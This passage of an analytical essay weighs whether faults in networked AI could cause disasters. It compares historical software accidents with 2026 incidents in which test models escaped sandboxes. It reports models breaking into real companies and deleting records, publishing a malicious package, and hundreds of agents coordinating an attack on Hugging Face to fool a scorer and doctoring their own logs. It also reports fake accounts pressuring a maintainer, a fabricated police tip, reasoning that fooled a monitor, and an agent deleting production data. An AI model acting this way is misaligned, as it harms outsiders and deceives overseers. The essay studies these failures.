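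A milder form of the same tendency does occur in ordinary training. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it infers what its grader is like and adapts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. The company notes that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without any special prompting.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that made the mistakes. There is some reason to trust their admissions, since Anthropic gains little by inventing flaws in a tenth of its environments. There is less reason to trust their explanations. Anthropic believes that its clean-up in the spring is a major reason why its production models behave better than the deliberately damaged one. That may well be right, but the company spent a month on expensive work and would like to believe it helped.

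### Dispositions without a known bug

Anthropic says that defects in training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, but are not the only cause of it or of that summer's incidents. Its later investigation of its own incidents supports the view that there are other causes. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of what it calls *biased reasoning*, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. It found no single cause. The habit appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the scoring did not directly reward it.

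A developer who finds a reversed sign can correct it, go back to an earlier copy of the model and be fairly sure that the problem is gone. Biased reasoning did not come from a faulty line of code, so Anthropic could reduce the habit by adding environments designed to teach good behaviour, but had no error to correct. The argument from bugs applies well to the reversed sign, but only loosely, if at all, to biased reasoning.

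Every copy of a model has the same internal numbers, so all the copies also share any bad habit learned in training. They would not necessarily work together, though. Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that models which care about their scores are in many ways safer than models that scheme for long-term power. A reward-seeking copy generally cares only about the reward for its current actions, so it has no goal in common with the other copies, and developers could satisfy many such models with few resources. Redwood Research still thinks that these models could cause some of the same catastrophes, and that they are more likely to appear than schemers, though easier to defend against. It expects the danger to become enormous if such models are ever far more intelligent than people. For present systems, the more likely result is many separate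 accidents, in which each copy damages whatever prevents it from getting a high score.

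## Accidents with ordinary networked software

Ordinary programs caused accidents through computer networks decades before anyone connected an AI agent to one. Investigators and the companies responsible have described the largest of these in enough detail to show what the fault was, how long people took to stop it and how much of the damage they could repair.

### A worm that copied itself too often

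In autumn 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to show how poor security was on the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. He meant it to spread widely without anyone noticing. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally didn't add another. But administrators could have faked that answer to keep the worm out, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he thought this was safe because shutting a computer down removed the worm, and computers were typically shut down every week or two.

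A computer that received seven of these checks a week would have gained about one extra copy between restarts. The real number of checks was far higher. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts from Cornell in a single night. At one extra copy per seven checks, that would leave about 32 extra copies by morning. Copies on a busy machine also sometimes failed to detect each other and kept running, which made the overload worse.

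The worm started at about five in the afternoon on 2 November, and by midnight it had reached universities and laboratories across the United States. Morris soon realized what was happening. At 3:34 in the morning, a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the overloaded machines and network delayed the warning for more than a day. Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of fixes by about five that morning. Many sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so the fixes could not reach them over the network. At Purdue University, Spafford's machines were too overloaded for him to read the emails about the worm, and he at first blamed a recurring hardware problem.

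The worm destroyed no files. Most sites had removed it by the evening of 4 November, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Somebody reportedly arrived at the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers by taking an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the worm and applying that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

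Morris broke into other people's computers on purpose, but the overload was an accident. The worm is still a good example of a faulty first version. A trial on a dozen machines might not have exposed the mistake, because each machine receives more checks as the number of copies grows.

### An update that missed one server

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, to prepare for a new trading scheme starting on 1 August. A technician missed one of the program's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

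*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, explains why one server mattered so much. The eighth server still held a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The feature split large orders into small ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the disused feature. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old feature on. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling without a working counter.

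Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted. It ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old feature. The emails were not meant as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as trading began, but their monitoring screen could not stop the orders. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within the first second, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could halt trading.

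Knight's engineers then made the accident worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and the old feature started running on those servers too.

Knight installed the update in stages over several days, but the scheme that used the new code began only on 1 August, so the code had little chance to fail during the earlier stages. The SEC concluded that a second technician's check could have prevented the accident. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure would have been a broader safeguard, because it would also have limited losses from faults that checks missed. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under a rule on market access.

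### A fix quicker than the recovery

CrowdStrike makes a security program that watches its customers' computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends out small files that specify what the program should look for. One of them, released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition for this type of file allowed it to test 21 pieces of information, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st, so the program did not need to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st item that did not exist. Because part of the program runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed.

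This mismatch had been on customers' machines for nearly five months. All twelve of CrowdStrike's automated test cases accepted any value for the missing item. A separate checking program approved the July file because it was also written on the assumption that the item would be there. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also relied on its success with four earlier files of this type. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four successes in a row leave a one in six chance that the next attempt fails, and these four files had never used the faulty part.

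CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others were crashing every time they restarted, so technicians could not rely on an ordinary download to repair them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) describes how the company published manual repair instructions and assigned hundreds of engineers to work with customers. By the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

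Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at hospitals and airlines, where TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports severe disruption. Neither CrowdStrike's nor Microsoft's account includes an estimate of the financial cost.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, starting with its own staff. It treated the small files as data rather than code and did not stage them in the same way. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A short wait would have been enough, because the machines crashed the next time Windows notified the program of a certain common kind of activity.

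### An outage that outlasted its cause

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began in its Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. An unlucky sequence of events triggered a fault that was already present in AWS's automation.

Before a computer can connect to a service, it has to look up the service's numerical address in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System. AWS used one program to plan updates to the addresses of its DynamoDB database service, and three independent copies of another program to carry out the plans. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had confirmed that its plan was new enough before starting, but by the time it reached the main address, the plan was far out of date, and it overwrote a newer one.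 Another copy was deleting obsolete plans and deleted this one, which left the service without any address. The deletion also blocked further automatic updates, so a person had to repair it.

AWS had added the extra copies for reliability, but the accident could not have happened with only one copy. This fits Perrow's claim that safeguards can interact in dangerous ways.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the address in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but most of the outage came afterward. While the address was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. It then tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

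New virtual machines could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers switched off part of that automation. The main outage ended after about fourteen and a half hours, but some data-analysis systems were unavailable until the next morning.

Customers could not open support requests for nearly three hours because of a problem similar to the maintenance agent's bug. AWS had designed its support site to bypass the account system if that system failed to respond. But the account system responded with wrong answers, so the site blocked legitimate customers.

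AWS runs its regions separately, which limited the damage. Customers with database copies in other regions could still use them. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. It did not publish an estimate of the outage's cost.

A month later, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, had an outage more like CrowdStrike's. According to Cloudflare's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file used to identify automated visitors, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on the network, where the software that read it failed because the file exceeded its size limit. According to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service, the outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the social network X, so AI companies can also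 lose service when a shared supplier fails.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed, and a communications fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights for hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had trouble. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reported that more than 450 million people could not send or receive email.

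The US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that anyone had caused them deliberately, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Many people had suspected a cyberattack. An earlier version of the article said that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade.

AI had an indirect role in at least one case. AI tools have been finding many security flaws in existing software, and organisations are hurrying to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. The US director of national intelligence blamed this kind of patching for the NSA's outage. At the same failure rate, ten times as many patches would on average cause ten times as many outages, and haste probably raises the rate. Such cases are weak evidence about bugs in AI systems, because the mistake is in the patch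 or its installation, not in the AI system that found the flaw.

Other explanations are less novel. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official whom McMillan interviewed, called the FAA's systems "ancient". Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment and says, based on over ten years of reporting, that large outages are almost never attacks.

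Coincidence is also more plausible than it may seem. Suppose that newsworthy outages are independent and happen once a week on average. About 0.4% of weeks, or roughly one every five years, would then have five or more. After the first few made headlines, journalists probably also covered some outages they would otherwise have ignored.

### What the accidents have in common

In most of the older accidents, people stopped the original fault within hours. Repairing its effects took longer:

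| Accident | First effective fix | Most systems working again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris worm | within 12 hours | about 2 days |
| Knight Capital | about 45 minutes | the loss was permanent |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | within 11 days |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | about 14½ hours |

An off switch would have done little to help the machines that CrowdStrike's file had already crashed. In accidents like that, the number of systems a fault reaches in the first hour matters more than how quickly engineers can write a fix.

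Only the worm was a first version, and the companies' systems had been in use for months or years. At Knight and CrowdStrike, a change activated an old fault, much like the "sleeping" bugs that Turchin and Denkenberger describe, and at AWS, unusual timing activated one. The accidents are therefore stronger evidence that testing misses serious faults than that early versions are especially dangerous. But they don't refute that danger, because established systems run far more often and control far more, so their faults have more chances to cause a large accident.

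Of these faults, only the Morris worm had to infect one machine after another. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare delivered their faults directly, and AWS's customers failed together because they depended on the same service. Differences between systems gave some protection. The Morris worm could run on only two families of computer, and all 210 attempts to infect machines at the University of Pennsylvania over twelve hours failed.

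Knight and AWS had other problems besides speed. Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once but let the program trade for 45 minutes because they did not know which part was at fault and had no clear rule for disconnecting it. Faults can also disable the systems people need to respond to them. The worm delayed the warning about itself, and AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own tools before continuing the recovery.

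### How far the comparison goes

Each of these programs repeated a fixed mistake, so once engineers understood it, they could predict what every other copy would do and apply the same correction everywhere. An AI agent's mistakes could be harder to trace, because it may act differently on different machines and may try another route to its goal if one fails. It may also catch mistakes that a simpler program would miss. For example, an agent in place of Knight's program might have detected that it had already filled the 212 orders.

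These accidents are also among the largest of their kind, which is why people remember them. They cannot show how often a faulty update causes serious harm, because that would require a count of all the updates that caused none. Microsoft says incidents on the scale of CrowdStrike's are infrequent, which is surely right, but it gives no rate.

This selection matters less for the modest conclusion, because a single case is enough to show that one fault can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or disable millions of computers without any hostile aim. For the strong conclusion, the selection makes the absence of a catastrophe more informative, since even the accidents that stand out for their size came nowhere near being one. The absence is still limited evidence, because by the 3/n rule, 38 years without a catastrophe since the Morris worm are compatible with a risk as high as 8% a year. That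 calculation also assumes that every year was equally dangerous, and the evidence is weaker still because far more depends on networks now than in 1988.

The damage was limited partly because the programs happened to leave most data intact. Crashed computers usually still had their data, and AWS's databases were intact when their address was restored. Experts told the GAO that a few changes to the Morris worm would have let it erase files on the computers it reached, or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

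## Incidents with AI companies' own models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that models under test had attacked computers or people outside the test. These cases are more relevant to the argument than the accidents at Knight or CrowdStrike, because most of the systems involved were early versions of powerful AI models with network access.

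Most of the cases began with a hacking test, usually a *capture-the-flag* exercise. Testers hide secret information, the flag, on a computer and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Companies want to know before a release how much a model could help an attacker, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking. The sandbox is then the main safeguard against the model attacking the wrong target.

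### A connection left open

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic started checking its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

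Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was meant to attack, then found a real company with the same name on the internet. It broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model expected its fictional target to install the package, but fifteen real systems installed it instead in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the database of a real security company it had not known existed.

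The package was installed on fifteen systems in an hour. Anthropic now believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to examine them. The package did not copy itself from one system to the next, and ordinary users seem to have been unaffected. One company's isolation was evidently weaker than the company had thought.

The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Somebody had set the computer holding its flag to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down during the exercise. The model searched for its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

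A fourth incident, the earliest, happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, so it could no longer reach the target. The model had no way to abandon the exercise, and it broke into outside systems.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the larger number counts every run in which Claude might have obtained internet access. The rate that matters is the one among runs that did obtain it. If only 600 runs had a working connection, that rate would be one in a hundred. Four of the six runs were repeats of a single test, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

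After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model reasoned and did in each run. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that serious break-ins were rare at Anthropic, although a similar search by AI agents had already missed one.

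OpenAI had a similar accident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found a case in which OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. The site had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, as in the Opus 4.7 runs. If the same faulty test caused both accidents, this was a common-mode failure, in which two companies had the same accident because they shared a supplier.

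### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's larger incident involved far more agents than any of these, and the agents cooperated. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research studied it for six days at OpenAI's offices. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, where each agent must break into a program through a particular weakness. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", which was the main model in the attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal service, which was not designed to hide one user's activity from another.

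Some of the tasks in ExploitGym were unintentionally impossible, because nobody could break into the program through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents on the shared service. On the evening of 8 July, one of them turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days.

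Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could probably have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part.

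This sequence resembles Perrow's normal accidents, in which small failures combine. The tasks were broken, a shared service connected agents that should have been separate, and the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. None of these faults alone would have hurt Hugging Face. Unlike the valves and pumps in Perrow's accidents, the agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and the attack required them to join it anyway.

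The agents also cooperated more than some theories of AI behaviour predict. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, because the results would help the others. Redwood Research had argued that copies of a model have no common goal if each cares about its own score. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. METR's explanation is that they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. A fault that gives one agent a motive to misbehave can evidently give hundreds the same motive at once.

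METR found that agents had altered the record of their own commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations it saw were small tests meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but accident investigators depend on such records. METR's counts are approximate because it had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

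### Connections left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that on 28 July, the institute's security staff saw data leaving a test system. They reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst of these, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

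Every run in this case had a connection, so the results give something closer to a true failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The other models together did so in one of 79. The rate for Mythos 5 is nearly 5,000 times the one in 23,500 from Anthropic's review. The tests were different, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap shows that the smaller figure would be a misleading estimate of how often a model takes such actions once it is online.

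Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the hacking tests.

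One of these cases closely fits the definition of a side effect. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

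OpenAI also disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The main incidents compare as follows:

| Model | Early version? | Why it had a connection | Who was affected | How long it went on or unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, a training checkpoint | Misconfiguration | Outside organisations | About seven months |
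| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, before release | Misconfiguration | One company, in four runs | Up to about three months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, before release | Misconfiguration | 15 systems, one company's database | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes, never released | Misconfiguration | Unrelated organisations | Up to about three months |
| OpenAI's internal model and others | Mostly | Escape from a sandbox | Hugging Face, OpenAI itself | The attack ran for about two days |
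| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at AISI | Both were new | Deliberate | Software maintainers and others | Seen on 28 July from outgoing data |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No, already released | Deliberate | Philadelphia police | Over two months |

These incidents all did much less damage than the Knight and CrowdStrike accidents. The worst confirmed harm was stolen credentials, some deleted records and a great deal of repair work. The incidents partly support the modest conclusion, because they show that early versions do reach and harm outsiders without anyone intending it, but they don't yet show harm that is both widespread and costly. None is an example of the strong conclusion, since none of these models controlled power stations, weapons or anything else that could kill many people.

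### Hours to react, and nobody watching

In these incidents, people had plenty of time to react, contrary to the argument's third premise that a networked fault acts before they can. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. It reached the real internet at about the 30th and published its package at about the 1,400th. According to Anthropic, each run lasted at least about ten hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, anyone watching would have had at least seven hours to stop it between those two points. OpenAI had more than two days between the first message on the main board and the start of the attack.

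Anthropic did not monitor its tests closely enough. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software check only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It started the review that found the first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three within about a day of starting the review and told the affected organisations three days later. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

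No model's run lasted more than 34 hours, so the months-long delay did not prolong any single attack, but it did allow later ones to happen. Irregular had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and each test had an unintended open connection. If someone had read the January transcript that month, Anthropic would probably have found the misconfiguration before Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 encountered it.

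OpenAI had earlier signs too. It said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A model first gained administrator rights over the shared service on 26 June, twelve days before the main board existed. The attack faded largely without intervention. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, though METR could not determine why, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date.

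Automatic defences did better than people reading records. PyPI's software removed the malicious package within an hour, and the AISI staff noticed their incident from network traffic. An ordinary spam filter on the Philadelphia police site caught the false tip, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

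### Operational failure or misalignment

Whether these incidents are evidence for an argument about bugs depends on their cause, and Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July, it thought its three cases were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The company had told the models they were offline and given them an exercise that involved attacking something, and they attacked what they could reach. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a model could not tell from a realistic target alone that it had left the simulation.

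On this reading, Mythos 5, like the maintenance agent, did what its developers asked and acted on false information from a faulty set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took much the same view even after Anthropic had moved away from it, stating that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its own security and the models. In September it described two forms of misalignment: what it called biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in a self-serving way, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

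Early in the transcript, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When security companies' machines began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic replayed parts of those runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That looks more like a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction could have prevented, though a careful person would have asked before deleting another company's records.

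The AISI case is harder to blame on operations alone. Nobody had left that connection open by mistake, and other models in the same challenge mostly stayed within bounds. The institute accepts that its design and configuration choices partly enabled the behaviour. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise think better security controls alone won't prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

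Both causes were necessary in Anthropic's incidents, so arguing over which was the true one is not very useful. Suppose a company does 100,000 test runs, accidentally leaves the connection open in 1% of them, and has a model that attacks outsiders in 20% of the runs where it can. The company should expect 200 incidents. Making open connections ten times rarer would reduce that to 20, as would a model that attacks a tenth as often. Doing both would reduce it to two.

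Closing the connection ends the danger in that test, but the model keeps its disposition wherever else someone runs it. These incidents are therefore part bug and part misalignment by the test suggested earlier (whether correcting the code fixes the behaviour). The bugs also brought out the misalignment in at least one way, because an agent that can't finish its task legitimately shows how far it will go to finish it. Opus 4.7 could not reach its target, the research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that nobody could do.

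### Replaying the runs

Anthropic based its new diagnosis largely on *resampling*. Researchers restart a model at a chosen point in an old transcript, edit its input, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. This lets them test causes rather than rely on the model's own explanation.

They first checked whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. They showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as such, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task prevented it from doing so.

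Next, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone beyond the sandbox only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have done so less often as that belief weakened, so this result is the best evidence against the July account.

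There was a limit. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to use only the systems in the task also worked, briefly:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
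| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If this pattern holds for longer gaps, a rule given at the start of a run of 1,881 actions would presumably have had much less influence on the model by the end. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity influences it more than the instruction does.

The research model did better, but not as well as it first seemed. In July, its decision to stop was the main reason for optimism, because it was the newest of the three models. When Anthropic replayed the run from just before that decision, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If a model that continues once tends to keep going, most runs would not stop at all. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

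Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns every time it was restarted from the point where its target went down. When it was restarted from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of an explicit option to stop, a simple design fault, may therefore explain a large part of this incident.

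Every replay in these experiments begins with a transcript in which the model has already begun a course of action, so some of the misbehaviour may be imitation of the earlier transcript. Another weakness is that language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, which seems right.

The institute ran its own study, so the evidence does not come only from the company that made the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the institute's test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 again frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its human targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

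Such reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that check it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's argument that the environment was simulated was persuasive enough to convince the monitor. A developer who relies on the model's account of an accident may conclude that there was none, and so take longer to notice the fault.

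### Whether early versions did worse

Nearly every serious incident in the table involved an early version, but companies also give early versions the most dangerous tests and remove the usual safeguards for them. It is therefore unclear whether the incidents support the first premise or result from the test conditions. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked the three main incidents. The early versions may have behaved no worse than related released models would have with the same tests and safeguards.

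A fair comparison of early and later versions would put both in the same situation. Anthropic came closest when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If that 30% rate held in real use and runs were independent, the chance of at least one such action in ten runs would still be about 97%.

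Mythos 5.1 is the next version of Mythos 5, so the fall from 80% to 30% fits the idea that a first version is worse than later ones, though there may also be another explanation. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were correct. They may behave better on the real internet, or they may have learned to write this before doing what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suspects that better training environments account for some of the progress. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

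Other comparisons don't show a steady improvement with each new model. Anthropic was more worried by Mythos 5's behaviour than by that of the older Opus 4.7, and the research model of similar ability behaved better than either. Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months when it wrote to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as *persistence*, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Claude did this in everyday jobs as well as hacking exercises. In September, Anthropic had argued that the more serious behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

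The incidents do support a narrower claim, that developers don't yet know what early versions of their systems will do. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its limits, so they did not reveal behaviour this severe. Anthropic has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. It also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate all four of its incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

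## Failures of AI agents in everyday use

Released products keep their usual safeguards, unlike models in a hacking test, and most people use them for ordinary work. But the products handle customers' real data, often with permission to delete it. Some accidents are well documented because the people affected described them publicly within hours.

### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, that held the live database.

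Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI agent deleted his company's production data in nine seconds. This also deleted the backups, because the cloud provider, Railway, kept them in the same volume. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and staff at the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

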